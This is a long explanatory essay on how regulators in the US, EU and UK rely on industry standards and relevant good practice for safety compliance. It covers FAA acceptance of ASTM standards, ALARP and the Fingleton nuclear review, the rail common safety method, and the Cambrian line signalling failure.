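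The FAA also rejected the tables that set out which requirements apply to which kinds of aeroplane. It struck them from more than 40 clauses of F3061 and from at least eight other standards. Its own Policy and Standards Division will decide which requirements apply. The industry committee therefore supplies most of the engineering content, while the FAA keeps control over who has to comply.

A regulator can also make its acceptance of a standard stricter when the standard itself has not changed. In May 2025 the FAA accepted the 2020 edition of F2490, a guide to calculating an aircraft's electrical load, with no specific changes. In November 2026 it accepted the same edition only with several changes, including replacing "should" with "must" throughout.

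A footnote limits the whole acceptance by stating that the methods are "intended for traditional part 23 airplanes, not for novel designs", which need separate evaluation and perhaps modified methods. The 2025 notice gave pilotless and vertical take-off aeroplanes as examples of designs that might fall outside its scope. The FAA did not give general acceptance to either of the two standards on electric propulsion, though an applicant may propose them for a single project. This caution seems right, because much of the support for the accepted methods comes from experience with conventional aeroplanes. It also means a company with a new kind of aircraft gets the least help from the standard.

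The FAA stated in the notice, which Ryan quotes, that "conformity with the guidance document is voluntary only". Using the ASTM standard is voluntary, but an applicant still needs some accepted means of compliance, and the FAA describes accepted consensus standards as the quickest route. A small manufacturer would need a strong reason to choose another route.

### A duty to follow good practice

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates plants that hold large quantities of highly hazardous chemicals. Its process-safety rule, 29 CFR 1910.119, requires an employer to document that equipment complies with "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices". The rule does not list these practices, so the employer has to choose suitable documents and follow them.

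In a 2016 enforcement memorandum, OSHA explained which documents count. They include codes that governments have widely adopted, such as fire and electrical codes, and consensus standards such as ASME's code for process piping. Documents that no balanced committee has approved can also count, such as the Chlorine Institute's pamphlets on handling chlorine. A company's internal standards can count too, for instance where no published document covers the hazard. OSHA also told its inspectors to pay attention to a document's wording. "Shall" normally marks what its authors considered a minimum for controlling the hazard, while "should" marks a preferred approach, and an employer may have good reasons for choosing another.

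Suppose an inspector finds that the pipe leading to a relief valve (which lets gas out when the pressure gets too high) is narrower than an industry document recommends. She cannot treat the document as law. If the employer contests the citation, the case goes to an independent review commission, where the government has to prove that the rule applied and that the employer broke it. The employer may answer that it followed a different recognised document, or that the recommendation was only a "should". The employer is better placed than a reactor owner, who has to persuade the NRC in advance. But the employer must still have documented its compliance, and having no record can itself violate the rule.

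A separate provision covers old equipment. If a vessel was built to a code that is no longer in general use, the employer must determine and document that the vessel's design, maintenance, inspection, testing and operation are safe. The employer therefore cannot use the age of the code as a defence, but does not automatically have to rebuild the vessel to the current edition.

The drawback is that no authority has told the employer beforehand that its choice of document is good enough, and the employer may not find out until an inspector disagrees. Trade associations challenged the first version of OSHA's explanation, issued in 2015, and the 2016 memorandum replaced it.

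### The European presumption of conformity

Many EU product laws state essential safety requirements in general terms and leave the technical detail to standards. The European Commission asks a recognised European standards body to write a standard for a particular law. If the Commission finds the standard satisfactory, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that a product built to this harmonised standard meets the essential requirements the standard covers, which is known as a presumption of conformity. The EU's AI Act uses the same mechanism.

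The Pressure Equipment Directive of 2014 governs pressure vessels, and the main harmonised standard for them is EN 13445. A manufacturer who follows EN 13445 doesn't have to explain why its formula for wall thickness is adequate. A manufacturer may use the ASME code instead, but must then show in its technical file how the design satisfies the directive's essential requirements. For the more hazardous vessels, an independent organisation called a notified body must check the manufacturer's work in either case.

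The presumption moves part of the burden of proof to the authorities, who can still rebut it. If inspectors find that a vessel built to EN 13445 is dangerous, they can order it off the market, but they have to give reasons. A national government that thinks the standard itself is deficient can object formally, and the Commission may then withdraw or restrict the reference. The Commission cannot redraft a clause as the FAA did with the engine mounts, so the standards body has to make any correction.

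### Industry drafting, paid access and old editions

All four devices leave much of the drafting to people who work for the regulated companies. This is deliberate policy in the United States, where a 1995 federal law requires agencies to use consensus standards instead of writing their own, unless that would be unlawful or impractical. The worry is that companies will write requirements they already meet.

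Regulators reply that they help to write the standards and then review the result, and that industry's engineers know things no agency could learn alone. The FAA's decisions of November 2026 support this reply. For at least 18 standards, the agency either required specific changes or withheld general acceptance. But reviewers can only correct what they recognise as wrong, and rejecting a method is easier than supplying a better one. When the FAA rewrote the main lightning clause in F3061, it used almost the same words as section 23.2515 of its own regulations, which states what an aircraft's systems must do during and after exposure to lightning but not how to design or test them. OSHA's device offers less protection, because an employer may rely on a document that no agency has reviewed.

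The second complaint is that people have to pay to read the rules. Standards bodies sell their documents, and US law allows an agency to incorporate one by reference if it is "reasonably available" to the people it affects. In a helicopter safety directive, the FAA (2026) said the incorporated material met this test partly because interested parties have access to it in the normal course of business. A commenter on another directive told the FAA that its practice often fails the legal test.

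Standards bodies answer that sales pay for the drafting, and some let people read incorporated standards online for free. Courts have still moved towards openness. In 2023 a US appeals court held that a non-profit could post incorporated standards online, in a case brought by ASTM and two other bodies. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission should have released several harmonised standards on toy safety, because they form part of EU law. The fees matter little to a company that builds reactors, but they can deter an outside critic. For example, anyone can read the FAA's new clause 4.1.6 for free, but they will normally have to buy ASTM's standard to see what the clause replaced.

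The third weakness is delay. The NRC adopted the 2021 edition of the boiler code in August 2024 and proposed adopting the 2023 edition in February 2026. By then, ASME had moved on to the 2025 edition. The NRC expected the update to save itself and the industry a net $9.5 million to $11.7 million, which gives a rough idea of what waiting costs.

The argument for the delay is that an agency needs time to examine a new edition and hear from the public. If the law adopted every edition automatically, a private committee could change the law by voting. Agencies can still shorten the wait. The NRC (2024) planned to approve uncontroversial code cases through direct final rules, which take effect unless somebody submits a significant objection. The September 2025 rule was a direct final rule, and the NRC's *Approval of American Society of Mechanical Engineers Unconditioned Code Cases* (2026) confirmed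 that it took effect four months after publication.

The FAA can move faster because its acceptance notices are guidance and do not amend Part 23. It accepted the 2023 edition of F3264 in May 2024, the 2024 edition a year later and the 2025 edition in November 2026. OSHA's rule does not specify an edition, so an employer can adopt a new one on the day it appears, but no public authority will have checked it first.

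## How British regulators use relevant good practice

British law sets a safety goal and mostly leaves employers to choose how to reach it, whereas OSHA's process-safety rule requires American employers to follow good practice. Under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, an employer must protect its workers, and anyone else its work could harm, "so far as is reasonably practicable". Safety specialists usually talk about making risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, which regulators treat as equivalent. The organisation that owes the duty is called the dutyholder. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) enforces the Act at chemical plants, offshore platforms and many other workplaces, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) does so on nuclear sites.

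### Weighing risk against sacrifice

The Act does not define "reasonably practicable", so regulators rely on *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1949 after the side of an underground roadway collapsed and killed a miner. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* quotes the key passage. The court required the mine's owner to weigh the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The owner may omit a safety measure only if it can show a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice.

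The court thus weighted the comparison in favour of safety. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a company would reject a measure that cost £1.2 million and brought benefits worth £1 million. Under *Edwards* the company would probably have to adopt it, because the cost exceeds the benefit by only a fifth. HSE gives the extremes: spending £1 million to save five people from bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 is not. No court or regulator has fixed where between these extremes a cost becomes grossly disproportionate. A company also cannot argue that it is unable to afford a measure, since ONR holds every dutyholder to the same standard regardless of its size or resources.

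### How good practice replaces the calculation

Dutyholders rarely have to do this weighing themselves. In most cases, an HSE inspector compares a company's controls with those she would normally expect in similar circumstances, which HSE calls relevant good practice. The Environment Agency's *Application of ALARP and BAT in nuclear industry*, a set of principles for nuclear sites, describes the same approach as the usual one. ("BAT" stands for best available techniques, a similar test in environmental law.)

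Suppose a company stores solvent in tanks, and HSE guidance calls for a wall around them that could hold 110 per cent of the largest tank's contents. The inspector asks whether the guidance applies to these tanks and whether the company has built the wall properly, but not how likely a leak is or what the wall cost per life saved. If the company wants to use other measures, it must convince her that they control the risk at least as well.

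Where good practice fully meets the ALARP test, a dutyholder need not weigh cost, feasibility and remaining risk afresh, because the people who established the practice already did so for the typical case. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, a since-withdrawn note for inspectors of hazardous installations, made this reasoning explicit. The dutyholder keeps the legal duty and must still show that the practice is relevant and up to date. In Toulmin's terms, the warrant is that a site of this kind with these controls has reduced its risks to ALARP, and the earlier weighing is part of the backing for that warrant.

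HSE set conditions for recognising a practice in HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003). Whoever formulated the practice must have taken account of:

- the risk to individuals, the risk of many deaths at once, and public concern;
- the sacrifice the practice demands and the benefit it brings;
- whether the controls are technically feasible and how far they reduce the risk.

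The practice should also remove hazards or control them at source where it can, and rely as little as possible on procedures and protective equipment, which depend on people behaving correctly every time. It must make clear which situations it covers and be specific enough to follow.

HSE consults employers, trade associations, unions, suppliers and other government departments, and aims for consensus, much as an ASME committee does. But HSE ultimately judges whether a practice satisfies the law, so a standard published by a committee becomes good practice only once HSE recognises it.

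### Which sources count most

ONR ranks the sources of good practice by the weight that a court would probably give them. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, a guide for its inspectors that it reissued in October 2025, gives this order:

1. approved codes of practice;
2. guidance that regulators have published, including ONR's own technical guides;
3. other written sources, such as guidance from other departments, British and international standards, and documents from industry bodies and professional institutes;
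4. unwritten practice that is well established across an industry.

Approved codes come first because the 1974 Act gives them a special status in court. If prosecutors prove that a company did not follow a relevant provision of an approved code, the court will find the company at fault unless it shows that it complied with the law in some other way. A company that followed the code has done enough to comply with the law on the specific matters the code covers. This protects the company much as the EU's presumption of conformity protects a manufacturer, except that departing from an approved code also counts against the company.

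An approved code gets its legal force from the Act, but relevant good practice as a whole has no such status. ONR tells its inspectors that the concept "has no legal basis" and comes from regulatory policy. No statute mentions it, and a dutyholder may choose another approach if it also reduces the risk to ALARP. A regulator's view of good practice is likely to persuade a court, but the court decides whether the dutyholder did what was reasonably practicable.

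The difference between persuasive and binding may not matter much to a company that wants a reactor approved. It needs ONR's agreement long before any court hears the case, and ONR does not usually accept less protection than current good practice would give.

### "Relevant", "good" and "practice"

ONR explains each word of "relevant good practice" separately. "Practice" includes equipment, training, maintenance schedules and operating instructions, as well as methods of analysis, design principles and risk targets. Both a spare valve and a rule for calculating how often a valve fails can therefore be good practice.

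In "relevant good practice", "good" means good enough to reduce the risk to ALARP. Best practice may be a higher standard, but the law does not require it, and ONR tells inspectors that they should not normally consider it. HSE warns its staff not to assume that a high standard is reasonably practicable just because a few employers have adopted it, since they may have done so to honour a deal with their workers or to be the best in their field. Inspectors should not enforce such a standard until HSE has evaluated and recognised it, and a company that has voluntarily exceeded good practice may return to it. Otherwise, a company that spent more on safety than required would raise the legal minimum for its competitors.

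A practice is "relevant" only in circumstances like those it was meant for. An inspector has to consider where the practice came from, what legal requirement it serves and how far the site differs from the typical case. ONR also discourages companies from picking clauses out of several standards when a single authoritative standard covers the whole subject, presumably because the clauses of one standard often depend on each other.

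Good practice changes as engineers learn more about a hazard, as new technology makes better controls possible and as controls get cheaper. It can also change because people stop accepting a level of risk they used to accept. Accidents often force such a change, as the Buncefield fuel depot explosion did in 2005. HSE also says it should accept weaker controls if sound evidence shows that a hazard is less serious than people thought, although it wrote in a note, since withdrawn, that it expected this to be exceptional.

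New plants must meet current good practice from the start. The owner of an old plant must compare it with current good practice and make any reasonably practicable improvements, which may mean a partial upgrade. ONR may accept that an upgrade is not worthwhile if the plant will certainly close soon, typically within ten years. A developer building several reactors to one design can generally use the last one as a template for the next without reopening the old ALARP arguments, if the risks are low, not too much time has passed and the developer takes account of what it has learned.

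### When good practice is only a start

Following good practice is less likely to be enough when an accident could kill many people or the technology is new. In these cases, HSE expects the dutyholder to follow any good practice that applies, look for other ways to reduce the risk, and adopt those that are reasonably practicable. ONR takes a similar approach and has a separate rule for cases where no code applies.

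How much a regulator demands of a dutyholder depends partly on the size of the risk. HSE's tolerability of risk framework, developed after the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, divides risks into three bands. An "unacceptable" risk is one that society will not normally accept, whatever the benefits. A "tolerable" risk is one that people will live with for its benefits if the dutyholder has reduced it to ALARP. A "broadly acceptable" risk is comparable to the ordinary risks of daily life, such as crossing the road, and regulators will not usually seek further reductions. HSE proposed a one-in-a-million chance of death per year as the upper limit of this band for a member of the public.

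Tolerability and ALARP are separate tests. A risk may be unacceptable even after the dutyholder has done everything reasonably practicable to reduce it. A dutyholder whose risk is broadly acceptable may still be breaking the law if it has failed to make a cheap improvement.

### A worked example

When good practice does not settle the matter, a dutyholder may put money values on both sides of the scale. Suppose a safety measure would cut the chance of an accident that kills ten people from 1 in 10,000 a year to 1 in 100,000 a year, at a plant with 30 years left to run. The yearly chance falls by 0.00009. Multiplying by ten deaths and 30 years gives

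*0.00009 × 10 × 30 = 0.027*

expected deaths averted. HSE's withdrawn note valued preventing one death at about £1 million, which makes this benefit worth £27,000. Prices have risen considerably since HSE adopted that figure, so the table below also gives results for £2 million.

The next step is to decide how far the cost may exceed the benefit before it is grossly disproportionate. ONR's guide reports factors that John Locke, a former head of HSE, suggested at the Sizewell B inquiry: up to 3 for risks to workers, about 2 for low risks to the public, and about 10 for higher risks to the public. The most the dutyholder would have to spend is the benefit multiplied by the factor.

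| People at risk | Factor | Limit at £1 million per death | Limit at £2 million per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, low risk | 2 | £54,000 | £108,000 |
| Workers | 3 | £81,000 | £162,000 |
| Public, higher risk | 10 | £270,000 | £540,000 |

At £1 million per death prevented, a measure costing £150,000 would be reasonably practicable if it protected members of the public who face a high risk, but not if it protected workers. At £2 million, it would be reasonably practicable for the workers too.

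These figures look more precise than they are. HSE warned in its note that estimates of accident frequency can be wrong by a factor of ten or more. If both probabilities in the example were ten times higher, the measure would avert 0.27 deaths and every limit in the table would be ten times higher. An error in the accident frequency can therefore matter more than the choice between factors of 2 and 10. The example also leaves out discounting and cleanup costs, which could be very large after a nuclear accident. Locke's factors are suggestions, and no court has adopted them as law. For these reasons, ONR treats such a calculation only as support for an engineering argument.

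### Why the sum cannot overrule good practice

Suppose the measure in the example is recognised good practice for new plants of this type and costs £600,000, which exceeds every limit in the table. ONR would not let the developer leave it out on those grounds. Its guide states that dutyholders should not use cost-benefit analysis to reject relevant good practice unless their alternative is demonstrably equivalent or better. The developer may still look for a cheaper way to get the same protection.

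HSE should already have considered costs and benefits when it recognised a practice as good, so a developer's single estimate is weak grounds for reopening that judgement. The developer also chooses many of the inputs and saves money if the estimated benefit of a control is low. Because accident frequencies are so uncertain, it could often find defensible assumptions that made an unwelcome control look too expensive. Where the consequences of an accident could be severe, HSE gives more weight to sound engineering and operating practice than to arguments about probability.

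If a regulator has recognised a practice that was never worth its cost, or applied it to a plant it does not suit, the rule stops the dutyholder from using the cost-benefit calculation that would most easily expose the mistake. The dutyholder then has to argue that the practice is not relevant, which is harder to settle with numbers. Owners of old plants have another option, because they may argue that the cost of bringing an existing plant up to date is grossly disproportionate.

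### The complaint about a ratchet

In 2025 the British government asked the economist John Fingleton to lead a taskforce on nuclear regulation, because new reactors were late and very expensive. Fingleton (2025) argued in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* that ALARP sometimes works as a ratchet that requires ever lower risks for negligible benefit. He wrote that designers treat ONR's guidance as a list of requirements because matching it seems the easiest way to get approval, and that some even call it "regulatory" rather than "relevant" good practice. When a new plant then includes an extra feature, regulators come to expect it in the next plant, so the standard rises although the hazard has not changed.

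Fingleton's examples come mainly from the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, a Hitachi-GE design that went through British assessment. Some ONR inspectors objected to the position of its spent fuel pool and cited Sizewell B's 30-centimetre limit on lifting as good practice, although Sizewell B is a fundamentally different type of reactor. One suggested alternative needed a ramp 230 metres long. ONR eventually accepted the original design, after much delay and expense. The dispute was about whether the Sizewell B practice was relevant, and Fingleton complains that it took far too long to resolve.

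In the same assessment, the designers added expensive air filters that reduced emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. If this is the public limit of 1 millisievert (mSv) a year, the filters cut the yearly dose by 0.0001 mSv. Under the standard model of radiation risk, each millisievert carries about a 0.005 per cent chance of causing a fatal cancer, so the filters would have cut the most exposed person's yearly risk by about 1 in 200 million.

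Fingleton also objected to ONR's numerical targets. ONR took the broadly acceptable risk of one in a million a year and divided it by the same risk per unit of dose, which gives 0.02 mSv a year for a person living outside the site. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 mSv a year, nearly all of it from natural sources and medical procedures. Regulators lowered the dose targets in 2006 because average doses in the industry had fallen, although ONR acknowledges that the estimates of risk had not changed significantly.

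The 2006 change is the best evidence for a ratchet, because it comes from ONR's own account. The reactor cases are harder to assess, since Fingleton did not publish the supporting evidence in order to let people speak freely. He also reported that one dutyholder, the Atomic Weapons Establishment, successfully argued for more proportionate earthquake protection at a new facility, saving about £94 million and nine months. The system could therefore produce a sensible result when a dutyholder was willing and able to defend its position.

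Defenders of the numerical targets say that inspectors use them only to decide when to stop asking for more, and that they bind no one. Fingleton replied that ONR describes the targets as reflecting modern standards, so inspectors and companies aim for them anyway. HSE's guidance already tells staff that ALARP does not mean continually raising standards or demanding every possible control. ONR's *Government regulators and industry unite on new efficient regulatory principles* (2026) maintained that the regulator had long applied proportionate principles, and announced a team to correct misunderstandings about good practice. Fingleton and the regulators largely agree on what the policy should be. They disagree about how far inspectors and companies have drifted from it, and a few case studies cannot show how common the problem is.

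### The argument over gross disproportion

The Review also challenged the *Edwards* test. In *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group*, a 2011 Supreme Court case about workers whose hearing was damaged by factory noise, Lord Mance called the phrase "gross disproportion" "an unjustified gloss on the statutory wording". In his view, the employer only had to show that it had done all that was reasonably practicable. The Review found that people disagree about whether this remark is binding. HSE and ONR have kept the *Edwards* test in their guidance.

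Fingleton recommended new legislation to replace gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate. It would take account of:

- the nature of the hazard;
- its likelihood;
- the severity of the harm and the number of people affected;
- the cost, time and difficulty of the measure;
- relevant official guidance;
- whether the measure might prevent a desirable activity.

The last item would be a considerable change. ALARP normally counts only the dutyholder's own sacrifice, so a company cannot reject a safety measure on the grounds that it would delay a power station the country needs. Fingleton wants that delay to count, because burning gas in the meantime also harms people's health.

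The proposed test contains no multiplier, so its exact effect on the worked example is unclear. If courts read it as an even balance between cost and benefit, the limit at £1 million per death would fall to £27,000 for everyone. The case for keeping a tilt towards safety rests largely on the uncertainty of the estimates. HSE pointed out in its note that they are so rough that a ratio of 2 may not differ meaningfully from a ratio of 1. An even balance would therefore lead companies to reject many measures that were worth their cost, and workers and neighbours would bear the consequences. This seems a good argument for some tilt, but it does not show that the factor should be as high as 10.

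The change could also affect people outside the nuclear industry, because the 1974 Act covers employers generally. In the note *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, Nail (2025), a lawyer at Burges Salmon, expected important effects well beyond that industry.

### The government's plan and its progress

In March 2026 the UK government accepted all 47 of the Review's recommendations. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), it promised an expert panel on tolerability by June, a consultation on proportionality in the summer, and revised ONR guidance in December. It aimed to finish all the reforms by the end of 2027, if Parliament's timetable allowed. It kept the legal dose limits, the standard model of radiation risk and HSE's general framework for other industries.

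The government was less clear about whether it would keep the *Edwards* test. Fingleton wanted to abandon gross disproportion, but in its plan the government promises in one passage to define the term in legislation and in another to clarify "proportionality". Defining gross disproportion could keep the tilt towards safety and quantify it, while replacing it could remove the tilt. The government also promised to maintain the present level of protection for workers and the public, which will be difficult if the new test requires fewer measures.

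Critics doubt the premise of the reforms as well as the details. In Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone argue that the reforms rest on assumption instead of evidence and downplay safety risks. 39 Essex Chambers' *A "Radical Reset" or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026) raises the possibility that the reforms will make regulators less independent. The plan would let ONR consider economic growth, climate and national security, whereas ONR's 2025 guide told inspectors they had no authority to weigh national needs such as "keeping the lights on".

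Progress has been uneven. ONR consulted on its revised safety principles from 27 July to 18 September and expected to publish the final version in December (Nuclear Industry Association, *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules*, 2026). It had also issued new guidance to make safety cases clearer and more proportionate (World Nuclear News, *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms*, 2026). But *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) cited a Centre for British Progress analysis that found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations. Some of the promised work on defining risk was more than 90 days late. In November, *UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027* (Bradstock, 2026) reported that the government was still aiming for the end of 2027, but that delays remained a concern.

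At the end of September ONR published a policy called *Using relevant good practice in regulatory judgement*. It confirms that the law does not prescribe good practice, and lets inspectors draw on sources from outside the nuclear industry. The government wants to go further by making dutyholders responsible for identifying the practice that applies to them, a job ONR's 2025 guide gave to regulators. The change should help a company whose design differs from earlier reactors, since it can propose a practice that fits. It will help less if the company lacks the expertise to defend its choice, and Fingleton found that many dutyholders rely on ONR's guidance because they lack this expertise.

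## How rail accepts a control by code, by comparison or by calculation

British inspectors normally accept relevant good practice as enough, although no statute requires them to. European rail law is more explicit. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) lists three ways for a company to show that the risk from a hazard is acceptable. The company can follow a code of practice, compare its system with a similar one that has a proven record (a reference system), or estimate the risk explicitly. Each is a warrant that the European Commission has written into law, with tests for when a company may use it.

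Rail engineers call the whole procedure the common safety method. The Commission amended it in 2015, and Britain kept its own version after leaving the EU. The Office of Rail and Road (ORR), Britain's rail safety regulator, explains the British version in *Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation and Assessment* (2024).

Changes are coming to both versions. According to ORR's *Impact of ROGS*, a 2025 review found that the British rules were working well, and ORR plans to publish amended guidance by the end of 2026, partly to show how existing duties apply to AI and other digital technology. Once an updated regulation is out, a committee will review the rail industry's own guide, RSSB's *Guidance on the Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation and Assessment* (2024). The EU's rail agency began preparing a wider revision in *Preparatory steps towards a CSM Review* (Michiels and Spanhoff, 2025).

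### Deciding whether the method applies

The regulation calls the company making a change the proposer. This is usually a train operator or track owner, but it can be a manufacturer. If the change affects safety, the proposer decides whether it is significant by considering how bad a failure could be, how novel and complex the change is, and how easily the company could monitor or reverse it. It must also count recent smaller changes to the same system, so it cannot avoid the method by splitting one large change into several small ones. The regulation sets no thresholds for these criteria. If the proposer decides that the change is not significant, it only has to document why, although other safety law still applies.

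For a significant change, the proposer defines the system and lists every reasonably foreseeable hazard in a hazard record. The proposer may set aside hazards with negligible risk, such as ORR's examples of a paper cut and a meteorite strike. It then applies one or more of the three principles to each remaining hazard.

Suppose a railway replaces the speed signs beside a rural line with a screen in the cab that shows drivers their speed limits. A central computer sends the limits to the trains by radio. Signallers enter temporary limits at a separate terminal, for instance where people at a level crossing cannot see far enough along the track to cross safely when trains run at normal speed. One hazard is that a train receives too high a limit.

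### Following a code of practice

To close a hazard with a code of practice, the proposer needs a written set of rules that passes three tests:

- railways widely recognise the code, or the proposer can justify it to an independent assessor;
- the code is relevant to controlling this hazard in this system;
- assessors can obtain the code on request.

European and international standards usually pass the test of recognition, as do many British industry standards. A proposer can use a code from aviation or shipping, but must convince the assessor that it controls the hazard on a railway. If a code passes all three tests and the proposer follows it, the law treats the risk as acceptable and requires no further analysis. The backing is mainly the judgement of the committee that wrote the code. Experience can also provide backing, since the regulation accepts successful use in similar cases as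 proof that a code is relevant.

For the speed limits, the proposer might cite the European specification for cab signalling. It would have to identify the clauses that deal with wrong limits, show that its equipment complies, and list any deviations. For each deviation, it would have to show that its alternative is at least as safe. If the specification covers the central computer and the radio link but not the signallers' terminal, it closes the hazard only for errors that arise between the computer and the train. For errors at the terminal, the proposer needs another code or a different principle.

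A proposer that relies on a code may limit its search for hazards to checking that the code is relevant and looking for deviations from it. This avoids repeating the work of the committee that wrote the code, but it also makes the proposer less likely to notice a hazard the committee missed.

### Comparing with a reference system

A reference system must have proved acceptably safe in use and must still qualify for approval under current rules. It must also have similar functions and interfaces to the new system, and work under similar operating and environmental conditions. If it meets these criteria, the risks it covers are legally considered acceptable, and the proposer can take the new system's safety requirements from the reference system's safety analysis or record.

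ORR expects a proposer who claims a system is "proven in use" to know how many unsafe failures have occurred, how many units are in service and how many hours a day they run. If another railway has run 200 terminals for 20 hours a day over ten years, with one unsafe failure, the observed rate is one per 14.6 million hours. The proposer compares this with the rate engineers predicted when they assessed the system.

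ORR doubts that a service record alone can justify a system whose failure could be very serious, because the acceptable failure rates are so low. It therefore expects the new system to meet the same safety requirements as the old one, including as much redundancy (backup components) and equally rigorous quality processes. The comparison depends on how engineers built the older system as well as how it has performed.

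Suppose the proposer finds the same model of terminal on another railway, where the central computer keeps the temporary limits in memory when it restarts. On the new line, the computer loses them and the terminal has to send them again. The other railway's terminals have never had to do this, so its record contains no evidence about it. The proposer must show that the new arrangement is at least as safe, using another reference system, a code or an explicit estimate.

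### Estimating the risk explicitly

The proposer can estimate how often the hazard will occur and how much harm it will do, in numbers, in words or both. The regulation requires this when neither a code nor a reference system covers the hazard, though ORR lets British proposers choose any of the three principles from the start. The method must represent the system in all its modes of operation, and minor changes in the assumptions must not greatly change the safety requirements. That condition is hard to meet if, as HSE warned, estimates of accident frequency can be wrong by a factor of ten. In Britain, the proposer must then reduce the estimated risk so far as is reasonably practicable.

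The 2015 amendment added numerical targets for electrical, electronic and programmable systems:

| Accident the failure could directly cause | Typical harm | Highest failure rate per operating hour | Equivalent in continuous running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many people affected, several deaths | 10⁻⁹ | One failure in about 114,000 years |
| Critical | Very few people affected, at least one death | 10⁻⁷ | One failure in about 1,140 years |

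A proposer that demonstrates the relevant rate does not have to reduce the risk of that failure further, provided it meets two other requirements. It must control design and manufacturing mistakes through safety and quality processes that are strict enough for the target under recognised standards. It must also record the conditions under which the system is safe and pass them to whoever integrates the system into the railway.

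The targets do not apply to purely mechanical equipment or to a country's railway as a whole. "Directly" means that no other failure has to happen before the accident can occur. A proposer may use a less demanding target if it shows that a barrier outside the system makes up the difference, or that the railway will stay as safe as it is now. A country can demand a stricter target through a national rule if it needs one to maintain its existing level of safety.

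At the level crossing, the most credible result of a wrong limit might be the death of one or two people on foot, which would make the target 10⁻⁷. If the same error could derail a full train on a sharp curve, the target would be 10⁻⁹. Drivers read a weekly notice of temporary limits. If the proposer could show that drivers would catch nine out of ten wrong limits from it before any harm occurred, it could argue for a target of 10⁻⁶ at the crossing.

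A software mistake could also cause a wrong limit, but the proposer, like users of IEC 61508, has no failure rate for such mistakes, and testing a system for long enough to demonstrate 10⁻⁹ is impractical. The proposer therefore relies on following a recognised development standard, so even an explicit estimate depends heavily on a code of practice.

### What the independent assessor can and cannot do

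An assessment body must check how the proposer applied the method and whether the results are sound. It needs accreditation or official recognition, and expertise in both risk management and the relevant parts of the railway. The proposer normally chooses the assessment body, and can choose one of its own departments if that department has separate management, took no part in designing the safety measures and is free from undue commercial influence.

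The assessor examines the safety processes and may check only a sample of the work in detail. It asks whether the list of hazards seems complete, whether the proposer applied each principle correctly, and whether evidence shows that the system meets its safety requirements. It then writes a report, and the proposer declares in writing that it has controlled all identified hazards to an acceptable level.

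The assessor has no veto. It cannot choose the principle for the proposer or, according to ORR, challenge a decision that a change is not significant. The proposer can reject its conclusions if it documents its reasons. Where a new system needs official authorisation, the regulator must accept the proposer's declaration unless it can demonstrate a substantial safety risk. Other assessors may not reopen an accepted report if the system will operate under the same conditions and equivalent criteria apply. (Britain and the EU no longer recognise each other's assessments.)

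These limits leave the company that controls the system responsible for safety, and spare it from proving the same thing repeatedly. They also make the first assessment very important, because a mistake in it can spread to every later project that relies on the report.

### The missing speed limits on the Cambrian line

In 2011 Network Rail, which owns Britain's main rail network, finished installing cab signalling on the Cambrian lines in Wales as a pilot scheme. Six years later, the system stopped sending temporary speed limits to trains. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) traced the reasons in *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019). The project predates the 2013 regulation, so it did not go through the common safety method. Network Rail approved the relevant equipment under European signalling standards and its own procedures, which also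 required a safety case and an independent assessor.

The central computer restarted itself shortly after 11 p.m. on 19 October 2017, as it did ten to twelve times a year. Each restart erased the temporary speed limits from its memory, so a separate subsystem, called GEST, was supposed to send them again. It didn't, probably because its database had become corrupted. The signallers' screen still showed all seven temporary limits as active, and the signallers allowed trains to run. The next morning three drivers passed through without reporting anything. A fourth train ran at about 80 km/h through a 30 km/h restriction for a level crossing before its driver reported a fault, but nobody was hurt.

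The specification required the signalling to control speed to SIL 4, the strictest safety integrity level, but the supplier, Ansaldo STS, had designed GEST only to SIL 2. Ansaldo's designers intended to make up the difference by having signallers compare the speed limits on the screen with a printed list after each restart. This reasoning has an exception, in Toulmin's sense, when the same fault can defeat both safeguards, because the second then adds little. One part of the GEST software both sent limits to the central computer and updated the screen. When that part failed, the central computer lost the limits but the screen still showed them.

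Neither the system nor the software requirements stated that the two functions had to be independent. RAIB thinks the programmers in Spain, who worked from requirements written in France, probably did not know that they had to be. The hazard analysis did not identify the shared software, and the test of the display did not check what would happen if it failed. If the safety case had included independence as a claim needing evidence, as Rushby recommends for such assumptions, somebody would have had to look for shared components.

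The safety case relied instead on a comparison with a product for a French high-speed line. It stated that GEST was based on the French product, that this product met its safety requirements, and that the changes for Wales preserved its safety. But the French design was unfinished. Its engineers later altered the central computer so that temporary limits survived a restart. They did this so that signallers would not have to ask track maintenance staff to check the limits, and did not realise that it also removed the danger. Ansaldo could have made the same alteration in Wales, but thought it unnecessary because the signallers checked the screen.

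The independent assessor, Lloyd's Register Rail, came close to finding the gap. It raised an objection in its most serious category because it had seen no full independent assessment of the French version. Ansaldo replied that its French client had not asked for a product safety case, and instead sent the client's review of the wider signalling system. That review had raised five points about GEST, all since closed. Lloyd's Register Rail accepted the review and closed the objection, so Network Rail's approval panel had less reason to look further.

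RAIB concluded that a rigorous safety case for GEST as a product would probably have exposed the flaw. Hitachi STS, which now includes Ansaldo, told RAIB that it would have been impossible to produce one because GEST ran on commercial hardware and software, and that the wider safety case contained the analysis. RAIB found the wider safety case an inadequate substitute. It also found that Network Rail probably lacked the experience to review the detailed requirements, and had not asked the assessor to review them critically.

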